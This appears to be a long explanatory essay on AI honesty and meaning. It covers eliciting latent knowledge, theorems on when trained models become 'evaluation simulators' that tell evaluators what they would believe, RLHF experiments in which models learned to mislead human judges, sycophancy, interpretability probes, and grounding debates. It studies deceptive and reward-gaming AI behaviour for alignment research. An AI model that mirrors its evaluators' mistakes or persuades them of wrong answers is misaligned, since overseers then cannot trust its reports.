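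For some properties this is right, and it makes the output of 0.7 much more informative. If annotators are a fair sample of the newspaper's readers and 70% of them find a joke offensive, then about 70% of the readers probably would too. The same goes for whether a name sounds old-fashioned or a greeting seems rude in a particular office, because these properties depend only on how people judge them.

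But the objection works only for the public whose responses matter. Suppose a public is 80% group A and 20% group B, and a post offends 10% of A and 90% of B. In a representative sample of annotators, about 26% will find the post offensive (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26). In a pool with equal numbers from each group, about 50% will, and in a pool drawn only from A, about 10% will. Each figure is correct for some public, but you can't tell from any of them that the post offends nearly everyone in B. Unless we specify the public, "offensive" isn't a definite property for the network to predict.

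People can also give labels that are wrong by their own standards. Chew and colleagues extend their model to cover this by giving each annotator a personal truth, which is the shared truth plus a stable personal difference. In their illustration, two people disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, but each gives the same answer every time, so neither is making a mistake. Two others both consider sarcasm offensive, but one fails to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss", so that person's label is wrong by their own standard. The annotators in Sap's experiment who weren't told about the dialect may have been in a similar position. If some of them would have judged the tweets differently had they known, a network trained on their labels would wrongly predict even what those same people would find offensive with that knowledge.

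Whether a task has one truth or several is partly an empirical question. Chew and colleagues studied it with 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. Acceptance should vary mostly between sentence pairs if some pairs are hard, and mostly between annotators if they have different standards. In the second case, certain annotators should also keep accepting each other's answers.

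The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between particular pairings of labeller and judge, and 0.02 between labellers. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better. By their own description, however, a clear case would show far more variance between labellers and between pairings than between items, and here there was less. The figures fit a mixture better, but four people are too few to settle the matter. Two annotators may also agree regularly because they share a crude rule of thumb, as Chew and colleagues acknowledge.

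For other properties, the objection fails however carefully developers choose their annotators. A person who is concentrating doesn't become angry because everyone in the room thinks so, and a patient's need for care doesn't shrink when the hospital spends less on it. Both kinds occur in law. A court's verdict makes someone a convict, so a model that predicts verdicts predicts who will be convicted, but not necessarily who committed the crime, because a court can convict the wrong person.

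Many labels mix questions that people's reactions settle with questions that they don't. "Toxic" may mean that a comment upsets a certain audience, that it breaks a website's rules or that it drives people away. The audience's reactions settle whether it is upsetting, but annotators can misread the rules, and they would have to count departures to know whether people leave. The ratings that developers use to train language models have the same mix, because the person rating an answer largely settles whether it was pleasing but not whether it was true.

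## Can correct feedback ensure that a model's answers are honest?

Even if the people who rate a model's answers are never wrong about which ones are true, training on their ratings may not teach the model to tell the truth about everything it can work out. Raters can only be this reliable about questions they can check, and people will also want answers to questions they can't. On those questions, the truth may differ from what the raters would think is true, and a model that learned to report either one would have earned the same ratings in training.

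### The vault and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault's machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so a network called the predictor helps to choose the actions. It predicts what a camera in the vault will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system evaluates many sequences this way and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these sequences stop a thief, but others let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their predicted footage looks just as good.

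If the predictor gets the footage right because its computation tracks the thief's tampering, then it contains information that its output doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. They focus on cases where the hidden fact affects the prediction. In other cases, the predictor may have no latent knowledge of that fact to elicit. The Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues tested often confused boards that allowed the same moves, and a predictor might likewise fail to distinguish a safe diamond from a perfect fake if the footage is the same either way.

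To get at the latent knowledge, developers could add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple scenarios in which people can tell what happened. At least two reporters would give perfect answers there:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
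- A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage, and works out what a person watching would conclude.

In the training scenarios, people always reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters have the same loss. If a thief later fools the camera and someone asks whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". By convention, both answers are about the diamond, but the human simulator's answer is only evidence of what a viewer would believe.

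Christiano and colleagues propose training methods that might rule out the human simulator, then look for a situation where each would fail. In one proposal, a person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. The operator knows what really happened and supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while a viewer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates this viewer gives a wrong answer in training, and the direct translator gives the right one.

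The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more careful viewer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter detects anything a human operator could do, so it fits the new labels as well as the direct translator does. But the vault's own system might find an attack based on physics that no human knows. The careful viewer would miss it, so the reporter would answer that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues then give the humans AI assistants that improve their understanding, and find similar counterexamples. They reject a method once they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, so a counterexample doesn't show that the method would usually fail.

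### Truthful answers and honest answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn part of this informal argument into theorems. They describe a model's situation with a causal influence diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows that mostly run from causes to effects. The variables include facts about the world, the model's answer and its reward. A variable is observable to the model if an arrow runs directly from it to the answer, and latent otherwise. The people who evaluate the answer have their own observable and latent variables.

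In one example, a model answers questions about the weather using a station's reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The reports don't mention sunshine, so sunshine is latent for both the model and its developers. The model may still be able to infer it, because sunshine affects the measurements. But the developers can't make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining, since they don't observe it. Sometimes the model and the developers receive the same data, but only the model can use them. For instance, a drone's laser measurements may mean nothing to the person who receives them, while the drone's software can use them to infer the shapes of nearby objects.

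An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value the model considers most probable, given what it observes. A model that puts the chance of sunshine at 51% is therefore honest if it answers "sunny", even though it is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Friedl and colleagues represent a model's beliefs as a second causal diagram, which may differ from the real one, and take no position on whether the model has a mind. Their theorems therefore assume that a model represents the world and don't show that any actual network does.

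An example from football shows how a call can be honest without being truthful. A referee relies on assistants who are right about offside 99% of the time. If they make a mistake and he repeats it, his call is honest but not truthful. Another referee has assistants who are always right, but he ignores them because he believes they have taken bribes. His wrong calls are also honest, but they result from a bad model of his situation rather than from a lack of information, as in the first case.

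Theorem 4.1 shows that if neither problem is present, honest answers are true. The argument has four steps:

1. Call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward however conditions change. According to an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, who are also among the paper's authors, an agent close to this standard must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment.
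2. Suppose the agent's observations settle the answer, so that only one value is possible given what it observes. A perfectly accurate model then gives the true value a probability of 1.
3. A nearly accurate model gives it a probability close to 1. Once the error is less than one half, the true value is more probable than all the others together.
4. The agent's best guess is therefore true, and reporting it honestly is the same as telling the truth.

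The second step is demanding. Even if assistant referees are right 99% of the time, their calls don't determine whether a player was offside. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments where the agent's answer affects its reward but nothing else that the reward depends on. That assumption may be reasonable for a weather reporter, but it is less so for a model whose answers change what people do.

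A simpler result doesn't require certainty. If infallible video officials check every call after the match, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one, he does best by calling whatever he thinks most likely. Rewarding true answers therefore makes honesty the best strategy, even for the suspicious referee, though this argument relies on the officials being infallible.

### When the evaluator makes predictable mistakes

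Friedl and colleagues apply their definitions to a model that checks computer code. An engineer judges whether each snippet is correct, and the model earns a reward if its answer matches the engineer's. They call a model an evaluation simulator if it always answers as the evaluator would. The term extends "human simulator" to include cases where the evaluator is a machine.

Suppose the engineer misses a certain kind of bug eight times out of ten. A model that recognises the bug scores an average of 0.8 points for answering "correct" and 0.2 for answering "faulty", so the false answer scores higher. If the engineer misses the bug only two times out of ten, and the misses are random, the honest answer scores higher, with an average of 0.8. Friedl and colleagues call the evaluator's mistakes learnable if the best prediction of the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth.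 By this definition, only the mistakes in the first case are learnable. Shared and random labelling errors differ in the same way, and they have different effects on the output that minimises cross-entropy.

According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. This result follows from how the paper measures capability and isn't a prediction about all good models. The paper's measure rewards agreement with the evaluator, so a model that honestly reports the bug earns less and doesn't count as robustly capable. A real network may fall short of the highest possible reward and stay honest about some cases its evaluator gets wrong.

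Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the language model to earn high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on these fallible judgements makes answers better or only more convincing. They trained two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One learned to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and the other learned to write programs.

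For the questions, the researchers tried both earlier judgements of arguments about such passages and users' general preferences between chatbots' answers as sources of ratings. They had too few ratings of programs to train a second network, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had found that people check programs with about two or three simple tests. 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience then judged answers from before and after the training, on 250 questions for each task. The judges had three minutes for a passage and ten for a program.

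| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate than before. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. In one example, a program from after the training passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. Yet the later program passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the earlier one often failed their first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less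 often, so the flaws in the reward probably caused the problem.

This is good evidence that training can teach a model to exploit people's mistakes in judging its answers, at least when they judge hard questions quickly. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because a model can become more persuasive about wrong answers even if it has no way of knowing they are wrong. Its answers then mislead people, but it has no better answer to report.

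### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

Theorem 5.2 covers the more surprising case, in which every judgement in training is right. Suppose the engineer judges 1,000 snippets correctly, and the model trains on those judgements. It then has to check 50 snippets whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice, though a capable model could find them all.

| | Matches the engineer on the 1,000 | Right about the 1,000 | Right about the 50 | Would match the engineer on the 50 |
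|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Evaluation simulator | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |

The honest model and the evaluation simulator get the same feedback on the 1,000 snippets, so it can't favour either. If the engineer also judged the other 50, the feedback would favour the simulator, which would earn 1,050 points to the honest model's 1,000, as in Theorem 5.1. This is underspecification again, but here the missing examples are the ones the engineer would label wrongly.

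Friedl and colleagues derive the theorem from a more general result about goals. They say that an agent's goal misgeneralises if the agent does as well as possible in training but competently pursues a different goal in new conditions. In an ordinary failure to generalise, a network loses its competence and might give random answers about unfamiliar code, whereas the evaluation simulator still predicts the engineer as well as before. Their proof uses an agent that pursues "agree with the evaluator" in all conditions. The evaluator is always right in training, so this agent also does as well as possible there at "say what is true". If the training method might produce any agent that does as well as possible in training, it might produce this one.

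A second engineer could find the bugs in ten of the 50 snippets and add those snippets to the training data with the right labels. A model that simulates the first engineer would then get those ten wrong, but one that simulates both engineers working together would get them right. The pair might still miss the bugs in the other 40. As with the vault's human operator, simulation and honesty differ in fewer cases when the evaluators are better, but the two are equivalent only if the evaluators would be right in every case the model might meet.

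### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 5.2 establishes only that a training method "may" produce an evaluation simulator. It gives no probability, so the proof is compatible with a chance of one in a million or with near certainty.

The theorem also applies only if the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents. Friedl and colleagues define this to mean that, for all the developers know, the method might produce any of them. Given that assumption, little remains to be proved except that the evaluation simulator does as well in training as the honest agent. The paper's abstract states more broadly that no strategy based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But a strategy could reward behaviour alone and still have an inductive bias that rules out evaluation simulators. If the developers knew that, the theorem wouldn't apply.

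The feedback in the theorem depends only on what the developers observe, such as the code and the model's answer. The theorem would not cover a method that rewarded a model for what its internal states represent, if developers could reliably read those states.

Finally, the paper assumes that people and the model divide the world into the same variables, which makes honesty easier. Christiano and colleagues worry that a model might predict the world very well without having anything that corresponds to "diamond" or "room". Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without shared variables, it's unclear what an honest answer to a question about the diamond would be.

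### Can inductive bias favour honesty?

Every real training method favours some of the functions that fit its data over others, so training might favour the direct translator by default. Christiano and colleagues considered encouraging this with a penalty for complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to map the predictor's variables to human ones. If the model of human reasoning took a million parameters and the mapping took 100,000, a penalty on the number of parameters would favour the direct translator.

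Their counterexample is a larger predictor. The size of the model of human reasoning depends only on people, but the dictionary may grow with the predictor. For a predictor that tracks atoms, even checking whether a person is in the room could take a complicated calculation. If the dictionary grew to 10 million parameters, the same penalty would favour the human simulator. They found a penalty for computing time more promising, because the direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. They could not rule out that a clever choice of training questions would make honesty the faster option. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that there is a method that works in every case.

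Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation show that a bias can help in practice. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. A strong model that perfectly simulated its weak teacher would copy all of the teacher's mistakes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that the strong models avoided some, but not all, of those mistakes without access to the true labels. The models did better if they had first trained on unlabelled material related to the task. This fits the idea that if a network already has a prominent representation of the right concept, that concept is simpler for it to learn than the teacher's particular errors.

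These students don't contradict Theorem 5.1, because they didn't earn the highest possible reward for matching their teachers. They were more accurate partly because they fitted the labels imperfectly. That is encouraging for mistakes that are complicated to describe, but a bias towards simplicity makes mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as "agree with the user", easier to learn. Harris and colleagues therefore propose telling the model about the evaluator's weaknesses instead of relying on this bias to correct the mistakes.

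In evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt describes the evaluator whose feedback the model will receive. After training, the developers put a description of a better evaluator in the prompt. In the first of two small experiments, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on political answers written from four slanted viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt named the viewpoint. At test time, the researchers asked for "UNBIASED" answers, using a label that had not appeared in training. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the model's answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels.

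However, the original model scored 82.0% before any training on slanted answers. Training on them without labels lowered the score by 32.2 points, and adding labels prevented a little under half of that loss. The judge also came from the same family as the model that wrote the training answers, and Harris and colleagues warn that it may favour the style of those answers.

The second experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A user gave an answer to a simple addition, and a model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether it was right. For a wrong sum such as 3 + 4 = 8, the basic reward was 1 point for rejecting it and s points for accepting it, where s represented how much the evaluator liked agreement. In training, s lay between 0.5 and 1.5. If those values are equally common, their average is 1, so a model that doesn't know s earns the same on average whether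 it accepts or rejects a wrong sum. For correct sums, accepting always earns more. Under the basic reward, always agreeing therefore earns as much on average as answering accurately.

A model that sees s in the prompt can do better by rejecting wrong sums whenever s is below 1. Harris and colleagues then tested such a model with the label for s = 0, which represents an evaluator who gives no credit for flattery. Averaged over nine runs, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The nine runs differed only in their random seed, but the model learned to follow the label in six of them and stayed as sycophantic as the original model in the other three.

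Both results are early evidence that such labels can work. They don't yet test the hard part, because the researchers knew every correct sum and about half of the training range already rewarded rejecting wrong sums. The method deliberately trains an evaluation simulator, then asks it to simulate an evaluator who can't be fooled. On questions that no evaluator in training could judge, the model might give its own best estimate, or it might answer as a very careful human would, like the reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses in the camera.

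### Reading the answer from inside the model

A model's internal states might show whether it is honest even if its answers can't. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models for testing this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained a copy of each of eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 models. The target output was the true answer if the prompt contained the name "Alice", and the answer given by a plausible but faulty rule if it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 52 + 31 = 93.

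The researchers then trained probes, small models that detect a property from a network's internal activations. They trained each probe to tell true statements from false ones using only prompts with Alice's name, then tested it on prompts with Bob's. This reproduces the ambiguity between the two reporters. In Alice's prompts, the true answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. In Bob's prompts, probes on the middle layers still mostly indicated the truth, even though the model's output was false. Probes on later layers sometimes matched the output instead.

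The best kind of probe closed 89% of the gap in AUC between false and true answers. The strictest test used only easy questions for training and only hard ones with Bob's name for testing. In that test, a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers had an AUC of 0.53 for telling true statements from false ones, and a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts had 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, which closed about 75% of that gap. Results varied between sets of questions, and the best probe closed only 40% of the gap on one set of science questions. The researchers also built a detector for unusual internal activity, which distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's with an average AUC of up to 0.95 without seeing any examples of Bob's errors.

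These results show that a model can contain usable information about the truth while its output is false, but not that probes can separate the truth from what an evaluator would believe. Alice's labels were correct even for questions that Bob gets wrong, so a probe that detected Bob's opinion would have done badly in training. In the vault example, the evaluator's opinion and the truth agree on every training example. A probe trained on those examples could learn to detect either one, just as a reporter could.

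The experiment by Wen and colleagues also shows that a probe's success on a specially built model may not carry over to other models. They tried a type of probe that had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.3%. On the wrong programs from their own model, even an improved version did little better than guessing. The result doesn't establish whether the probe missed information that was there or the model had no information that its programs were wrong.

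Later researchers have tried other ways to recover hidden information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, but the researchers could recover it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. They call this a proof of concept and recommend tests on more complex models.

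Other methods train a system to put internal states into words. LatentQA and Activation Oracles train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) contrasts them with its own method, which trains a second persona within the model that has direct access to the model's internal states. If developers train such a decoder or persona only on cases where they already know the answer, the same ambiguity arises as with the vault's reporter. Using the decoder's or persona's output as a reward could also change the activations it reads without making the model's answers more honest.

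## Does training on text alone rule out meaning?

A model can report honestly on a diamond only if something inside it is about the diamond. Some philosophers and linguists argue that nothing inside a language model is about anything, because the model has only processed symbols. They say it lacks grounding, the connection between symbols or internal states and the things they are about. Three easily confused arguments have dominated this debate, and each rules out a different range of systems.

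### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In his Chinese room argument, published in 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with books of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person uses the rules to work out which characters to send back. The rules are so good that the answers could have come from a native speaker.

1. A computer running a program does what the person does, which is to manipulate symbols according to their shapes.
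2. The person can do this perfectly without understanding any Chinese.
3. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle's conclusion applies to every program, whatever data it came from. If the books listed a neural network's parameters, the person would follow them by multiplying and adding. Critics replied that the system of person and books might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the books, leave the room and still understand nothing. He was probably right that the person wouldn't understand, but the critics' claim was about the system. A Chinese speaker's individual neurons don't understand Chinese either, so Searle needs to explain why a system can't understand more than whatever carries out its steps.

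Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. His example is someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters that the learner can't read.

1. Definitions connect symbols only to other symbols.
2. Symbols mean something to a system only if some of them connect to things without the help of further symbols or a human interpreter.
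3. A system that has only symbols lacks any such connection.
4. Therefore, its symbols mean nothing to the system itself, however much they mean to people who read them.

Harnad thought a system could ground its symbols by learning to recognise things from sensory input, and he suggested using neural networks to do this. His argument therefore applies to systems without senses, but not to programs or networks in general.

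Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a similar argument about language models. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers can use expressions to convey. The relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent, and understanding an expression means getting from e to i.

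In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar exchanges. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help.

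1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language.
2. The training data of a system that only predicts text contain the forms but not the other side of the relation.
3. A system can't learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. Therefore, a system can't learn meaning just by predicting text.

This argument depends on the training data, so a computer trained on different data might learn meaning. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations labeled by whether they succeeded. They also accept that A can read the octopus's messages as ordinary English. In that sense the messages have conventional meaning, but the octopus hasn't learned it.

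### How much of the other side is in the text?

Programming languages are a good test of the second premise, because a program's meaning can be stated exactly, as the output it gives for each input. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any program outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They call the test ridiculous and say that this is their point, since the data don't include what the model would need.

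Colleagues told Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short checks that state what a function should return for a given input. The two concede that a system could learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

That condition seems unnecessary. Suppose a file defines a function that squares its input, and a unit test states that the function should return 144 for 12. A network that predicts the next token can lower its loss on "144" by computing the square, even if nobody has told it what a unit test is. It might find a shortcut instead. Text alone can therefore contain both sides of the relation, but only because the inputs and outputs of programs can be written down in full. Physical objects such as coconuts can't be.

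Bender and Koller also argue that more text wouldn't help the octopus, because people keep thinking of new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system that learns rules doesn't need to memorise each case, and networks sometimes learn rules. In 2019 Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots answer it with sensible advice. Since people have written a great deal about bears and sticks, a sceptic can still say that this advice comes from patterns in text. The dispute is then whether a system that uses those patterns well enough knows what the words mean.

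### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that words get their meaning mainly from things outside language. In their example, a postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Nobody has considered all these possible stamps in advance, so a list of stamps can't fix the concept. The possible stamps share a role, which is roughly that people pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered. On this theory, a concept's meaning is its conceptual role, the way it relates to other concepts such as payment, letter and delivery.

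If so, we can't use a model's architecture, training data or training objective to determine whether it has meanings. We have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces those movements. They also think meaning comes in degrees. People had a concept of water long before they discovered it was H₂O, and the discovery enriched that concept.

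Some of their examples don't refute the view they are meant to challenge. They point out that "aphid-sized accordion" is meaningful although no such thing exists. But Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of communicative intents, which they say can be about purely hypothetical worlds. The phrase is also made from "aphid" and "accordion", which do refer to things.

A more serious difficulty is that the relations among symbols may not determine what the symbols stand for. Piantadosi and Hill discuss the equation f = m·a, where force equals mass times acceleration. Similarly, voltage equals current times resistance, so if a system contains only three symbols and the fact that one is the product of the other two, it could describe either mechanics or electricity. The squaring network had the same ambiguity between areas and probabilities. More relations rule out more interpretations, but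 perhaps not every wrong one. A reader can learn from ordinary descriptions that most people write with their right hand and that the heart leans to the left. But unless the reader already knows which side one of these is on, a mirror image of the world fits those descriptions equally well.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of conceptual role that matters for some concepts and not others. Bender and Koller accept that language models learn a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. Both sides therefore agree that a text-only model can learn many relations between words while missing some of their links to things, but they disagree about whether the relations count as meaning without those links. The answer may vary by word, since "prime number" seems to need no such link and "left" clearly does.

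### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern, a philosopher, and Tal Linzen, a linguist, question whether a speaker needs its own link to a thing to refer to it. They draw on a tradition that includes Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, illustrates the idea with personal names. A man is called James because someone gave him the name and others picked it up, not because he fits a description.

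The words in a model's training data have histories of this kind, which lead back through many speakers to coconuts and ropes. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for a model's words to refer. On their view, the octopus could refer to coconuts without being able to pick one out, as Putnam could refer to elms.

Søgaard objects that a history of this kind is too easy to get. A model that has learned only that capital letters often follow full stops is also causally connected to its training text. In another of his examples, two models trained on the same data complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on "slams" and the other on "Benny". The first seems to understand the sentence better. These cases show that the right history isn't enough for understanding. They are a weaker objection to the narrower claim about reference, because Putnam could refer to elms even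 though he understood them poorly.

Kripke's own account creates a bigger problem for the claim that a model's words refer because of their history. He held that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the speakers they got it from. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" is not using the name to refer to the emperor. If reference requires this intention, a model must have it or something equivalent. The right history isn't enough, since we don't think a photocopier refers to elms when it copies the word "elm". Bender and Koller doubt that predicting text could provide the intention. Piantadosi and Hill think that large models probably do some implicit planning when they produce a sentence, but that is a claim about what happens inside the models, so the history of the words can't establish it.

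### Matching one set of relations to another

Søgaard's own argument starts from the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Researchers can treat each list as a point and measure the distances between points. Suppose that in an English model "dog" and "cat" are 1 apart, "cat" and "car" are 4 apart, and "dog" and "car" are 4.5 apart. In a German model, "Hund" and "Katze" are 1.1 apart, "Katze" and "Auto" are 4.1 apart, and "Hund" and "Auto" are 4.4 apart. Someone who knew no German could use the distances alone to match each German word to the English one. With thousands of words, researchers have built bilingual dictionaries this way without any translated examples. They have also found similar matches between language models and models of images.

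Søgaard distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns what text is about. He then argues as follows:

1. If language models learned only syntax or inferential semantics, researchers couldn't extract bilingual dictionaries from them without translated examples.
2. Researchers can do this.
3. Therefore, language models learn more than syntax and inferential semantics.

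The first premise is doubtful, because the matching method uses only relations between words. People who speak English and German live in the same world and say similar things about it, so their words are related to each other in similar ways. That would explain the dictionaries without any link from words to things. Piantadosi and Hill cite the same kind of result as support for conceptual roles.

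The matches with images are better evidence, since one side of the match isn't text. Søgaard claims only that they support weak referential semantics, a connection to some representation of the world, rather than strong referential semantics, a connection to the world itself.

Philosophers have objected since the 1920s that structural similarity is too easy to find, because given enough objects, one can always define relations among them that copy a given structure. Søgaard replies that the measure of distance is fixed in advance, so a good match between a language model and a set of images is not trivial. This is a fair answer, but the match still shows only that someone could connect the two. For example, a street plan without any names might fit Lisbon perfectly because a surveyor drew it there or because a child's random drawing happened to match, and only the surveyor's drawing would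 be a plan of Lisbon.

The example suggests that structure and history are both needed, which is close to Søgaard's conclusion that internal and external causes both ground reference. He adds that models use these distances to draw inferences. Some theories hold that this use, or the training that selected it, determines what a state represents.

### Does a model bypass the problem?

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models pick up systematic relations from text but deny that this grounds words in the world. People have already made that connection by perceiving things, handling them and holding one another responsible for what they say, and models use the traces of it left in text. According to Floridi and colleagues, models therefore bypass the grounding problem without solving it, learning that people say Paris is the capital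 of France but not that it is.

They compare two routes from a person's situation h, which includes a question, to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults texts and interprets them. On the other route, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. The model's output is sound if all its claims are among those the human route would give:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

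Suppose we ask what photosynthesis needs, and the human route gives "light, carbon dioxide and water." If the model answers "light and carbon dioxide," its answer is sound but incomplete. If it answers "light, carbon dioxide and soil," its answer is unsound, which Floridi and colleagues call a hallucination. Their diagram also has an arrow for experience that runs directly from people to the world, but no such arrow from the model.

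The diagram clarifies their position but isn't evidence for it, because they chose where to draw the arrows. They also say that hallucinations are unavoidable, but their definition doesn't support this. Under that definition, a model that refuses every question never hallucinates, because it makes no claims. A true discovery would also count as a hallucination if no human source supported it.

Floridi and colleagues mainly argue that a model inherits grounding from people without possessing it. But people also inherit most of what they know. Someone who has never been to France learns from books and teachers that Paris is its capital, and we don't say that this person knows only what people say about Paris. Floridi and colleagues can reply that the person has seen other cities and can be asked to justify the claim. That difference is real, but the example still shows that relying on other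 people's grounding isn't a defect in itself. The objection must then be the one Harnad made, that a text-only model has no grounding of its own to start from.

### Supplying the meanings as training targets

Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply if developers include meanings in the training data. Brasoveanu and Dotlacil (2026), in *The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on such data. The input was a sentence, and the target was a list of numbers representing its truth conditions (the circumstances in which it is true).

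A simple way to build such a list is to sample many possible situations and record 1 for each one in which the sentence is true and 0 for the rest. Suppose "Charlie plays chess" gets 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and "Charlie is outside" gets 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. Charlie plays chess in two of the five situations and is outside in one of those two, so the probability that he is outside given that he is playing chess is one half. The lists therefore represent how probable one fact is given another, as well as what each sentence claims. *Distributed Situation Models* (Brasoveanu, 2026) used 250,000 sampled situations to train a network that produces representations of this kind.

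The researchers wanted to know whether the networks could interpret new sentences by combining familiar parts. This ability, called systematicity, has been part of the dispute over neural networks since 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that nothing about a neural network guarantees it. Their example was that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. As *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later showed that systems built from structured symbols don't guarantee systematicity either.

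Brasoveanu and Dotlacil's 2025 slides on an earlier stage of the project describe the design. The sentences were about a miniature world with three people, three games, three toys and four locations, which gave 44 basic facts. The networks trained on about 6,500 sentences and then took four kinds of test:

| Test | What was new | Had the network trained on this meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Word | A synonym, such as "soccer" for "football", with a particular person | Yes |
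| Sentence | A pair of people in a sentence with "beats" or "loses to" | Yes |
| Complex event | A game in a new location, such as chess outside | Only on its parts |
| Basic event | A person with a new toy, such as Charlie with the doll | No |

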